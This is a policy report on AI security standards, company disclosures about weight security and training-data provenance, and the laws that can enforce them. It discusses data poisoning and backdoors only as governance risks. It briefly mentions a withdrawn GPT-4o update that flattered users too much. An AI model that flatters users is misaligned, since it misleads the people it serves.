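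In EN 304 223, ETSI explains that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. They therefore "shall" document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. The next provision lists the minimum detail to record, such as the address of each page and the date and time of download, but it uses "should", which makes it a recommendation. A laboratory that wrote "we crawled the public web in spring" would arguably meet the requirement, but it could not look up which pages it had downloaded or exactly when unless it had also followed the recommendation.

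The "shall" provision also covers only data from public sources, which excludes the 5,000 medical consultations that the firm bought from a contractor. For those, the firm has to keep an audit trail of how it manages the dataset, but documenting the source is only a recommendation.

The Profile's provenance task, PW.3.2, is a medium-priority recommendation, so its wording is weaker. But it covers all data used for training, testing, fine-tuning and alignment, whether public or private. It also includes documenting which data has no known origin. Neither of the other two specifically requires this.

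Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation "shall define and document a process" for recording provenance. The organisation decides what the record contains, though the guidance suggests details such as who created the data, who changed it and when control of it passed to someone else. Organisations should also consider whether they need to verify provenance, according to the guidance. An organisation can leave out the provenance control entirely if it documents a justification, for example that its risk assessment found the control unnecessary.

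The ETSI standard is therefore the most useful of the three for a laboratory that trains on web text, if the laboratory follows the recommendation as well as the requirement. The Profile suits the firm better because it includes the contractor's data. A customer who wants the benefits of both could use a contract to require a source and date for every document or delivery, and a list of everything whose source is unknown.

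Such a term would be easy to check. If 5% of the records lacked a source, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An auditor could use the sample to find missing sources but not to verify the ones listed. If a contractor lied about where its examples came from, the firm's records would be wrong too, and the auditor would have to contact the original source to find out.

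### What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show?

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only document in the table against which outside bodies routinely certify organisations. The process leaves many decisions to the organisation:

1. It decides which of its activities the management system covers.
2. It assesses its AI risks against criteria that it has set itself.
3. It chooses controls, compares them with the 38 in the annex, and writes a "statement of applicability" that justifies what it has included and left out.
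4. Its managers approve the plan and accept the risks that remain.
5. It audits itself at planned intervals and corrects any failures.
6. If it wants a certificate, an outside certification body audits the system.

A certificate shows that the auditor found this system in place and working as the standard requires. If a certified firm's assistant starts to omit drug allergies, in breach of the firm's own requirements, the firm has to correct the problem, deal with the consequences, look for the cause and check whether similar faults exist elsewhere. An uncertified firm might do the same, but the hospital would have less reason to expect it.

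The certificate doesn't show that a particular model is secure. The audit examines how the organisation manages AI and doesn't require anyone to attack the model or search it for backdoors. A laboratory could unknowingly train a model on poisoned data and keep its certificate, as long as it had followed its documented processes. It could also decide that stronger protection for its weights was too expensive, have a manager accept the risk, and still conform to the standard.

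The scope of a certificate matters too. A company might certify the team that runs its customer service chatbot and leave out the data centre where it trains models. It could then truthfully advertise the certificate, although no auditor had looked at how it stores weights.

How closely an auditor examines training data may depend on the questions they ask. The assessment firm Schellman lists suitable questions in *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001—and ISO 9001—Can Help* (2024), including checks for poisoning under the control on data quality. The control itself requires only that the organisation define its quality requirements and ensure that the data meets them, so the standard does not require any particular test for poisoning.

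The hospital should therefore ask for the scope and the statement of applicability as well as the certificate. If these don't mention training data or the storage of weights, the hospital needs other evidence, such as a report from an outside security test. A certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard on information security management, would be more relevant to who can access the firm's servers, but it also applies to a management system rather than a model.

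Certificates can also go out of date quickly. ETSI (2026) argues that point-in-time audits are no longer enough for AI systems, which change through updates and retraining. Its specification TS 104 008 describes automated, continuous assessment instead. This could work well for measures that leave a digital trace, such as a signature on every new version of a model. Changes in staff attitudes to security would be much harder to monitor automatically.

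### Several flexible standards or one testable baseline?

NIST favours flexibility in both the Profile and its planned AI overlays. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 similarly allows organisations to combine established frameworks, other international standards and their own experience.

The main argument for this approach is that developers face different risks. Attacks and defences also change faster than standards committees work. ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years to develop and publish, so a precise test in its first draft might have been obsolete by publication. A fixed list can also encourage companies to do only what is on it.

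The UK government and ETSI favour a common baseline. The government wrote the Code because companies in the AI supply chain need clarity about which basic requirements to implement. In ETSI's (2026) announcement of EN 304 223, Scott Cadzow, who chairs its AI security committee, called the standard "a common, rigorous foundation for securing AI systems".

A baseline makes suppliers easier to compare. If two firms both claim to follow the Profile, the hospital has to find out which items each omitted. If both conform to the same set of "shall" provisions, it can at least assume that neither has skipped one. A small firm also benefits, because it doesn't need an expert to decide which parts of a long document apply to it. In the UK consultation, 80% of respondents supported the government's plan for a voluntary code and a later standard, which is some evidence that the idea is popular but doesn't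 show that they want a strict test.

EN 304 223 provides a common baseline, but only part of it is testable. An assessor can easily check whether a developer has published hashes, but would find it much harder to decide whether protection is "proportionate". Another provision requires developers and system operators to ensure that systems can withstand adversarial attacks. Prompt attacks succeed so often that no current developer of AI agents could meet this requirement if it were taken literally. ETSI acknowledges elsewhere in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite security controls. Assessors would have to decide how much resistance is enough, and they could reasonably disagree.

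Standards bodies are working on more exact measures. A draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, described in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution achieves its security goal. Its subjects include the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. ETSI has also published 18 metrics for data quality. Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that tests of the metrics on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias, neither of which concerns poisoning.

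The better approach probably depends on the measure. An outsider can check whether a developer signs its releases, records the source of each document or requires two people to approve an export of weights. These measures would suit a short baseline for all developers, with exceptions for those who publish their weights. No test can establish that a model has no backdoor, so a pass mark would give buyers false confidence. Developers need room for judgement there, but they should have to describe what they tried and what they found. ETSI could make its baseline more testable by changing "should" to "shall" for page addresses and download times.

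## How widely are the practices followed?

A software firm may only state that it follows a security standard, or it may back the claim by signing an attestation, showing its records or letting an outsider audit them. The table lists these forms of support from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What the hospital might receive | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A sentence on the firm's website | It may apply to only some products or tasks |
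| Attestation | A statement signed by a named executive | The signer may be mistaken or dishonest |
| Documents | Access logs, data manifests, test results | The firm chooses which ones to show |
| Audit | An outside assessor's report | It covers only the agreed scope and period |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* describes what an audit of a model developer could involve and recommends an independent assessment at least once a year. The auditor asks for existing documents, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The auditor also checks what the documents cover, including whether they cover the environments where the developer trains its models.

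Public evidence on the use of the Profile itself is scarce. Nobody appears to have published a survey or audit of its use, and no leading developer appears to have publicly attested to following it. NIST keeps no register of organisations that follow the Profile and doesn't ask them to report. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page has no SSDF profiles from outside NIST, but this is only a weak sign of low interest, since a company can follow the Profile without writing one of its own.

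Some people use the Profile as a reference. For example, P-SSCRM's *SSDF-AI* page links the Profile's tasks to those of P-SSCRM, a framework for managing risks in the software supply chain. Such a mapping doesn't show that any company has carried out the Profile's tasks.

The mapping also oddly puts the three training data tasks (PW.3.1 to PW.3.3) in the row for "Security-related contract terms". This may be left over from when PW.3.1 concerned suppliers. A company that read only this row might add a clause to its supplier contracts and believe it had dealt with data poisoning.

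A company can also carry out the Profile's tasks without mentioning the Profile. For example, a laboratory that signs its models is carrying out task PS.2.1 even if its staff don't know about NIST. The better evidence is therefore about individual practices, and most of it comes from studies of what companies publish.

### What did companies promise the White House?

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. In the third, they promised to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights, including through cybersecurity measures, a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff whose jobs require it. The Profile's tasks PS.1.1 and PS.1.3 include many of the same measures.

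Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how much evidence companies had published of keeping their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of them about model weights, and searched for documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores each. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest by discussion with colleagues.

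The average company scored 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments. Eleven companies scored zero on it, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators. Google and Amazon must have satisfied one each, which gives an average of

(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (16 × 3) = 8 / 48 ≈ 17%

This matches the figure in the paper's summary. Another passage gives 22.9%, which is impossible with these company scores.

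Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme against insider threats. This is a worrying result if it reflects what companies actually do. But a zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and there are at least three possible reasons for that:

- The company may not protect its weights well.
- It may have few secret weights to protect. Some signatories mostly use other companies' models, and Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models.
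- It may protect its weights but say nothing about it. The companies had not promised to publish evidence on this commitment, and some may have thought that doing so would help attackers.

The study therefore can't establish how many signatories kept the promise. The number could be as high as 16 if all 11 silent companies had good security. It could also be below five, because even the companies that scored points supplied only their own descriptions of their security.

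### Did companies stay silent or neglect security?

A later study suggests that at least some companies scored zero because they had not disclosed their practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. Eight met the indicator for disclosing how they prevent theft or unauthorised release of their model weights.

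The index's category scores imply that the eight were AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. IBM had scored zero on weight security in the White House study, which used evidence from only a few months earlier. IBM is more likely to have started describing its security than to have built all of it in those months. Wan and colleagues say their index led some companies to make new disclosures.

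The rise from 5 of 16 companies to 8 of 13 doesn't show that security improved, because the studies covered different companies and the index's criteria were less demanding. A company needed only one adequate description to get the index's point, whereas the White House study also checked for an insider programme and limits on access.

The five companies that did not earn the point were Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney and xAI. The first three had released their model's weights, so they had less reason to describe protection against theft, although IBM and AI21 Labs had also released theirs and earned the point. Midjourney and xAI kept their weights private and disclosed no adequate protection for them, which should concern their customers more.

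Some companies say that describing their security would weaken it. This is reasonable for details such as the location of a backup or the threshold for an alert, but a general description gives an attacker little help. Wan and colleagues argue that companies can meet their indicator with little or no loss of security. They point out that Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough to meet it, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

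### How much do developers reveal about training data?

Developers reveal much less about their training data. Companies scored an average of 31% on the index's 12 indicators for how they acquire data, and 15% on the five for the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on those five. IBM was the only company to disclose its sources of licensed data, although journalists have reported many licensing deals by others.

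These scores measure what companies publish about their data, not how well they check it. A developer could keep the address and download time of every document, search them all for poison and still score zero because it published nothing. A company could also score points for publishing a complete list of its sources without having checked any of them for poisoning.

Secrecy still has drawbacks for customers. If a website turns out to have served poisoned text, the hospital can't tell whether the laboratory's model learned from it unless the laboratory discloses it. The index also found that only seven of the 13 companies disclosed which other models theirs depended on. Users of the coding tool Cursor lacked this information when its maker built Composer 2 on a Chinese model.

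IBM received full marks in both data categories, so at least one commercial developer can disclose its data practices in detail. However, IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, far less than the leading models, and it mainly serves businesses. A frontier laboratory probably has more data sources to list and more competitors who would study the list.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of this fall occurred because the researchers introduced 55 new indicators and made several others stricter. The drop in participation is a clearer sign of growing reluctance. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

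### What do the leading developers say about weight security?

Many developers have published safety frameworks, which describe what they will do as their models become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one, more than twice as many as a year earlier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists model weight security as an element of 11 published policies. Promises to protect weights are therefore common among frontier developers. A framework describes what a company intends to do, so readers would need other evidence that the company has done it.

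The best-known recent comparison of developers, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), can't show how widely the practices are followed. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on six areas of safety, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

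None of these grades, including Anthropic's C+ and xAI's F, measures how well a company guards its weights against theft. The institute says it can't assess spending on weight security because companies rarely disclose it.

The institute also sent the companies a survey asking how far they had implemented their own frameworks, and five replied. The table combines their answers with results from the two earlier studies.

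| Company | Weight security in the White House study (to end of 2024) | Published measures against weight theft (2025) | Score for disclosing how it acquires data (2025) | Own account of its safety framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 67% | Yes | 25% | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | 67% | Yes | 8% | Implementation in progress |
| Google | 33% | Yes | 33% | Fully implemented |
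| Meta | 0% | No | 33% | Substantially implemented |
| xAI | Did not sign | No | 0% | No reply |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No | 17% | No reply |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | No | 17% | No reply |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Not scored | Not scored | No framework published |

The last column contains statements, the weakest kind of evidence in the first table, and the Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims. The survey asked companies that had substantially implemented their frameworks what was missing and when they would add it. The published answers from Anthropic and Meta don't include this information.

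Google also qualified its answer, saying it had implemented everything required by its policy and "the risks we have detected". In 2025, its framework recommended protection ranging from about RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. If Google had not detected the abilities that call for stronger protection, it could truthfully report full implementation with fairly modest security.

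Z.ai, formerly known in English as Zhipu AI, has published no safety framework, but in the survey it ticked all five measures for responding to an emergency, including a live drill and a successful test, within the past year, of returning a model to an earlier version. These measures would be a good start on the Profile's task of planning how to respond to a flaw (RV.2.2), but a customer can't confirm them from the survey.

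OpenAI gave stronger evidence on the same subject. It said it had used its rollback mechanism in 2025 to withdraw a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users too much. Users could notice the change, so this claim doesn't rest entirely on OpenAI's word. OpenAI also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, and has a published policy for handling such reports. Anyone can check that both exist, and they fit the Profile's tasks on collecting reports and disclosing vulnerabilities (RV.1.1 and RV.1.3).

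Another of OpenAI's answers shows how much a developer's safety work can depend on weight security. Before releasing GPT-5.5, the company tested versions trained to comply with every request, but it did not test whether fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks could make it more dangerous. It considered this appropriate for a model whose weights it doesn't release. It did run such fine-tuning tests, on biology and cyberattacks, for gpt-oss, whose weights it published. Anyone who stole GPT-5.5's weights could do the kind of fine-tuning that OpenAI left out of its tests.

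Independent checks are rare. The reviewers credited Anthropic with committing to outside audits of its safety framework and recommended that Google DeepMind and Meta set up such audits. An audit of a safety framework might cover little about training data or access to weights, so its scope would matter as much as it does for an ISO certificate.

### How do the claims compare with known incidents?

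*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* quotes Anthropic as saying that it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The claim is hard to test because "most attackers" could exclude the states and criminal groups most likely to succeed. The essay argues that RAND's SL3 was appropriate for the models of the time, since criminals might steal the weights and publish them.

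According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the reported unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor happened on the day Anthropic opened the model to a limited group of users. The commentary describes it as one of a cluster of security lapses at the company.

The incident doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim, because the group reportedly accessed the model without copying its weights. But the Profile's advice on least privilege (PS.1.1 and PO.5.1) addresses the weak point. A company could protect its weight files very well and still lose control of who uses the model if it doesn't protect its contractors' accounts as carefully.

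In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. The breach resembles the theft of design knowledge, which RAND now rates on a separate scale from the theft of weights. Measures that protect a weight file, such as encryption or approval by two people, would not have stopped it.

A few incidents can't show which company is more secure. Attackers have more reason to target the companies with the best models, and companies that monitor their systems well will discover more intrusions. A developer with no known breaches could have good security, monitor poorly, or not have disclosed its breaches. Incidents are most useful for checking specific claims. If a company had said that no contractor could give outsiders access to an unreleased model, one case of this happening would refute the claim.

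### How well do ordinary companies manage?

Most organisations that build on AI models resemble the software firm or the hospital more than they resemble Anthropic. OpenText's *New Survey Findings*, based on a global survey with the Ponemon Institute, reports that more than half of enterprises had deployed generative AI in some form. Only about one in five respondents said their organisation clearly understood the cybersecurity risks of AI and was actively managing them.

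OpenText sells security software, so it benefits if companies think they are behind. The figures also come from people rating their own organisations, and a careful security team may rate itself lower than a careless one because it knows what it hasn't done. The survey is decent evidence that many companies feel unprepared, but it provides little evidence of which practices they lack.

In a second survey, on software development, 58% of teams ship code faster than it can be reviewed for security (OpenSSF, 2026). OpenSSF supported the research along with the software company ActiveState and the LF AI & Data Foundation. The reviews cover code in general, and the original SSDF already recommends them. A team that can't keep up with them will probably also struggle with the Profile's extra checks on models and data.

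Researchers can measure some practices without asking companies. Anyone can download a model's files from a public model hub and check whether they use a safe format such as safetensors and whether they are signed. Counting how many of the most downloaded models do each would give better evidence on PS.2.1 and PW.6.1 than a survey would. The count should also record whether the producer names the expected signer, as IBM does for its Granite models.

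### What encourages companies, and what holds them back?

Customers seem to have some influence on how much developers disclose. The four developers in the transparency index that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing data, computing power and other inputs. A business that builds on a model answers to its own customers and regulators, so it has a reason to ask where the model came from. But four companies are a small sample, and selling to businesses evidently isn't enough by itself, since Amazon, one of the four, scored only 17% for disclosing how it acquires data and zero for disclosing the data's properties.

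Asking companies directly can also help. After the researchers sent the 13 companies their draft scores, the companies corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators each, and scores rose by almost ten points on average. Some of this information may already have been public but hard to find. Even so, a hospital that sends its supplier a list of precise questions may learn more than it would find on the supplier's website.

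Public rankings seem to put less pressure on companies. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, a ranking can bring the worst performers up to the average but won't do much to improve the rest.

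Insurers could in principle do more than either, by charging higher premiums to developers who can't show who has access to their weights. But to set a sensible price, insurers need to know how often weights are stolen and what a theft costs. There are few public cases, and the losses from a stolen frontier model could exceed what any policy would pay. Ordinary risks, such as a breach of the hospital's patient records through the assistant, would be easier to price.

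Computing hashes for a dataset takes little money or staff time, whereas meeting RAND's highest security levels could change how a whole company works. Companies have therefore had less excuse for neglecting the less demanding practices than for stopping short of SL5, the top level. A small firm may still find even the less demanding practices difficult if nobody on its staff knows how to set them up.

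Competition also discourages delay. A laboratory that spends an extra month checking its training data may release its model after a rival's. If the check works, nobody sees the benefit, and part of it goes to customers whom the fault would have harmed. Zabierek and Lord (2026), in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, make the same criticism of the software industry in general, where incentives "reward speed to market over customer safety". They argue that the burden falls on the customers least able to carry it.

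Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to be secretive about training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one. A detailed provenance record is useful after a poisoning attack, but it could also help an author prove that a developer used a particular book. Some developers might therefore not keep thorough records, which would be worse for security than keeping them secret. But a developer that expects to be sued also has some reason to keep good records, since they could show that it had a licence.

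The number of overlapping standards probably slows adoption too, especially in small firms. OpenSSF has joined Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (MOSAIC), a group that plans to map AI security initiatives and agree on common definitions. If that works, a firm could do a task once and cite it under several standards. Like many such efforts, though, it could instead just add another document for firms to read.

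### What do voluntary pledges achieve?

In May 2024, the US agency CISA launched Secure by Design, a voluntary public pledge for software makers. Companies that signed agreed to work towards seven goals over the following year, such as wider use of multifactor authentication and fewer default passwords. Hundreds of companies signed, according to *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

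The UK government started a Cyber Resilience Pledge in July 2026. *Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that more than 60 organisations had signed, including Microsoft UK, Vodafone and the retailer M&S.

The number of signatures measures how willing companies are to make a promise. To find out whether a pledge improved security, a researcher would need to compare what signatories did before and after signing with what similar companies did without signing. Many software makers were already adding multifactor authentication in 2024 because their customers wanted it, so some of the progress signatories reported would have happened anyway.

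It is also hard to tell how much the White House commitments changed what companies do. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% in the study by Wang and colleagues, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Signing two months earlier is very unlikely to have caused such a large difference. More likely, the White House first approached the companies that were already doing most of what it wanted, or those companies were quicker to agree.

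Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led CISA's Secure by Design work, left the agency and in November 2026 launched a nonprofit to promote the same idea. They say that AI is now finding flaws that have been in products for years, many of types that developers have known how to prevent for decades. This suggests that the pledge did not solve the problem, but it doesn't show that the pledge failed, because signatories could have improved considerably while old flaws remained in their products. Zabierek and Lord also have an interest in describing the remaining problem as large, since their nonprofit works on it.

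The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier voluntary promises to pause development on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

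This retreat concerns pauses, which could make a company lose its position in the market. Promises about security may last longer because theft hurts the company as well as the public. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it did not lower its existing protections for model weights, according to the GovAI analysis. But a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security. If someone uses a stolen model to attack a power grid, for example, most of the damage falls on other people.

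A pledge can still be useful if it makes violations easy to notice. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would satisfy it, apply to the right kind of company, and require public reports. The White House commitments did poorly on all three. For example, the White House asked Palantir and Scale AI for the same protection of model weights that it asked of OpenAI, and the commitments included no mechanism for checking compliance.

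Some of the Profile's tasks would suit a pledge of this kind better than others. A model producer could promise to sign every model it releases after 1 March and to publish the name of the expected signer. Any customer could check this within minutes of a release, but checking a promise to keep weights safe from insiders would require an auditor with access to the company's systems.

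## When can anyone be made to follow them?

NIST can't punish a company for ignoring the Profile, but others can turn its advice into a duty. The hospital can do this on a small scale through its contract with the software firm. Governments can refuse to buy from companies that don't follow certain practices, punish those that falsely claim to follow them, or pass laws. The main routes looked like this in late 2026:

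| Route | Who is bound | Covers training data or weights by name | Penalty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal software attestation | Producers of software for US agencies | Neither | Loss of the sale, liability for false statements | Withdrawn in January 2026, but agencies may still ask for it |
| Section 1513 | Contractors that supply AI to the US military | Both | None in the text, so contract remedies | Contract rule still to come |
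| False Claims Act | Anyone who bills the US government | Neither | Three times the loss, plus a sum per claim | In use, including for software security |
| Federal consumer protection law | Companies that mislead customers | Neither | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it | In use |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Weights | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable models | The model and its physical infrastructure | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Power to fine began in August 2026 |

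None of these rules mentions the Profile, so they don't require anyone to carry out its 48 tasks as a set. A company may still have to carry out some of them.

### Selling software to federal agencies

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021. The order led NIST to revise the SSDF and required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, to make agencies use it when buying software. OMB did so in memo M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), which required every agency to obtain a signed statement from its software producers that they followed NIST's guidance.

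A later memo, M-23-16, limited the duty to the producer of the finished product that the agency used. In March 2024, OMB and CISA issued a common form for the statement. If a producer couldn't sign, the agency could keep using the product only if it asked OMB for more time, according to *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts.

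M-22-18 did not name AI models, but it defined software broadly, to include applications, cloud services and products that contain software. If a federal veterans' hospital had bought the note-taking assistant, the software firm would therefore have needed to attest. But the form came out four months before the Profile and drew on the general SSDF, so the firm would have attested to how it built its code, not to how it checked its training data for poisoning. The laboratory behind the model would not have had to sign, because it didn't make the finished product. It is unclear whether a file of weights alone would have counted as software.

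The form also left out much of the SSDF. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* (Lipner), the head of the industry group SAFECode says this was his group's main concern about the form. He did not find it especially burdensome, since a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the SSDF anyway.

OMB disagreed and withdrew both memos on 23 January 2026 in M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). In the new memo, OMB criticises the old policy for "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and for neglecting insecure hardware. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs based on its own assessment of the risks.

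Agencies still have to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may keep using the common form, refer to the SSDF, and require suppliers to provide a software bill of materials on request. For a cloud service, the bill of materials should describe the live system, not just a test version.

M-26-05 mentions neither AI nor the Profile. It doesn't prevent an agency from asking for the Profile's tasks, but the agency has to write them into its contracts. Inside Government Contracts considers it uncertain whether, and how quickly, agencies will develop their own processes. The number of questions a supplier faces may now vary from none to a long list, depending on the agency.

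### Selling AI to the military

In defence purchasing, by contrast, Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI and then make contractors follow it. The act became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the text.

The section covers any AI system that the Department of Defense acquires, including its source code, weights, training data, algorithms and evaluation software. The framework has to address data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats. It must draw on NIST's SP 800 series as far as feasible, and the Profile is part of that series. Many of the Profile's tasks could therefore end up in defence contracts, although the department may choose other documents from the series.

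The section also indicates how strong the protection should be, whereas the Profile leaves that to the developer. The requirements depend on risk, and the strictest must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers that handle intelligence and military secrets. The department must prioritize the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest attackers most.

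A company is bound if it develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the department. If the software firm sold its assistant to a military hospital, it would be bound. The laboratory that published the underlying model might not be, because it has no agreement with the department. However, defence rules often require contractors to pass their duties on to subcontractors.

The section contains no penalty. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the section will be enforced through the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the rules for defence contracts, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). A contractor that fails to comply could lose a contract or become ineligible for the next one.

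CMMC is an example of how NIST's advice becomes binding. NIST wrote SP 800-171 as a guide to protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. The Pentagon then made it a contract term, and for years let contractors assess themselves. The Pentagon doubted those self-assessments, so CMMC added outside assessors for many contracts. The Profile could follow the same path, but SP 800-171 took about a decade.

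Section 1513 may take a while to have any effect. The Secretary had to report progress to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, but the section sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule. Neither appears to be public yet. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, so a contractor that dislikes a draft rule can argue that the law supports its objection.

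### Claiming more than a company does

A company that admits it follows none of the practices usually breaks no law. Falsely claiming to follow them carries a much greater legal risk.

The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment from the US government. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs a security statement without checking it may be liable. The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay. A company found liable owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

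Suppose that the software firm sells its assistant to a federal hospital for $1 million, in 36 monthly invoices, and promises that only two named employees can change the training data. In fact, the whole staff can. If a court decided that the government had lost the full price and counted each invoice as a false claim, with a penalty of about $14,000 each, the firm could owe

3 × $1,000,000 + 36 × $14,000 ≈ $3.5 million

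even if nobody had ever tampered with the data. The case would turn on what the firm said and what it knew.

The government has already used the Act against poor software security. In July 2025, the biotechnology company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over genetic sequencing machines it had sold to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The government alleged that the machines' software had security vulnerabilities. It also alleged that Illumina had neglected security in the software's design, development, installation and monitoring, and had falsely claimed to meet cybersecurity standards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illumina, DOJ Reach $9.8 Million False Claims Act Settlement* (2025). TechNadu reports that these included ISO and NIST standards.

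Illumina settled before any court ruled on these allegations. The case was the first against a medical manufacturer accused of failing to build adequate security into its software design, according to Crowell & Moring's *Hardening Software Security* (2025). It concerned sequencing machines rather than AI models, but the alleged failures are the kind the SSDF addresses. The same reasoning could apply to a supplier that falsely claimed to check its training data under PW.3.1.

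A former Illumina director started the case by suing on the government's behalf, and received $1.9 million, about 19% of the settlement. Such rewards may matter more for AI than for most products, because dozens of a laboratory's employees can see who has access to its weights but outsiders can't.

Companies that don't sell to the government face a weaker version of the same risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers. In 2020, the FTC accused Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping the keys that could unlock customers' meetings. Zoom settled without a fine and agreed to run a security programme with regular outside assessments. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can if the company later breaks the resulting order.

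All these laws work best against precise claims. It would be easy to prove that a laboratory had not signed a model it claimed to have signed, but much harder to prove that it did not "follow the Profile". Anthropic's statement that it is well protected against "most attackers" would also be hard to refute in court.

Liability for false statements gives companies a reason to say little. A careful lawyer might advise a laboratory to delete the detailed security page from its website, since each sentence on it could be used as evidence. Liability makes existing claims more reliable, but it doesn't produce new ones. A government has to require companies to publish those.

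### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 does this for weights. Its main duties have applied since 1 January 2026 to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. Among other things, the framework has to describe

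- how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
- how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, whether by insiders or outsiders.

The second item largely overlaps with the Profile's PS.1.3. But SB 53 doesn't set a level of protection, so a developer could comply by describing modest measures and following them. The developer could also name the Profile as a standard it uses, or explain that it uses something else.

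Once a developer has published its framework, though, failing to follow it is a violation, and so is making a materially false statement about following it. The developer may change the framework, but must publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons. Some of the safety frameworks companies wrote for themselves have therefore become enforceable in California.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A single fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company covered, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. The state does not appear to have fined anyone over weight security so far.

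SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and used it quietly, the developer might never have to report it under this law, even though the theft could do enormous damage and other developers would want to know how it happened.

Since January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners. The law supports the Profile's optional advice on disclosing where data came from, but it doesn't require anyone to check the data for poisoning.

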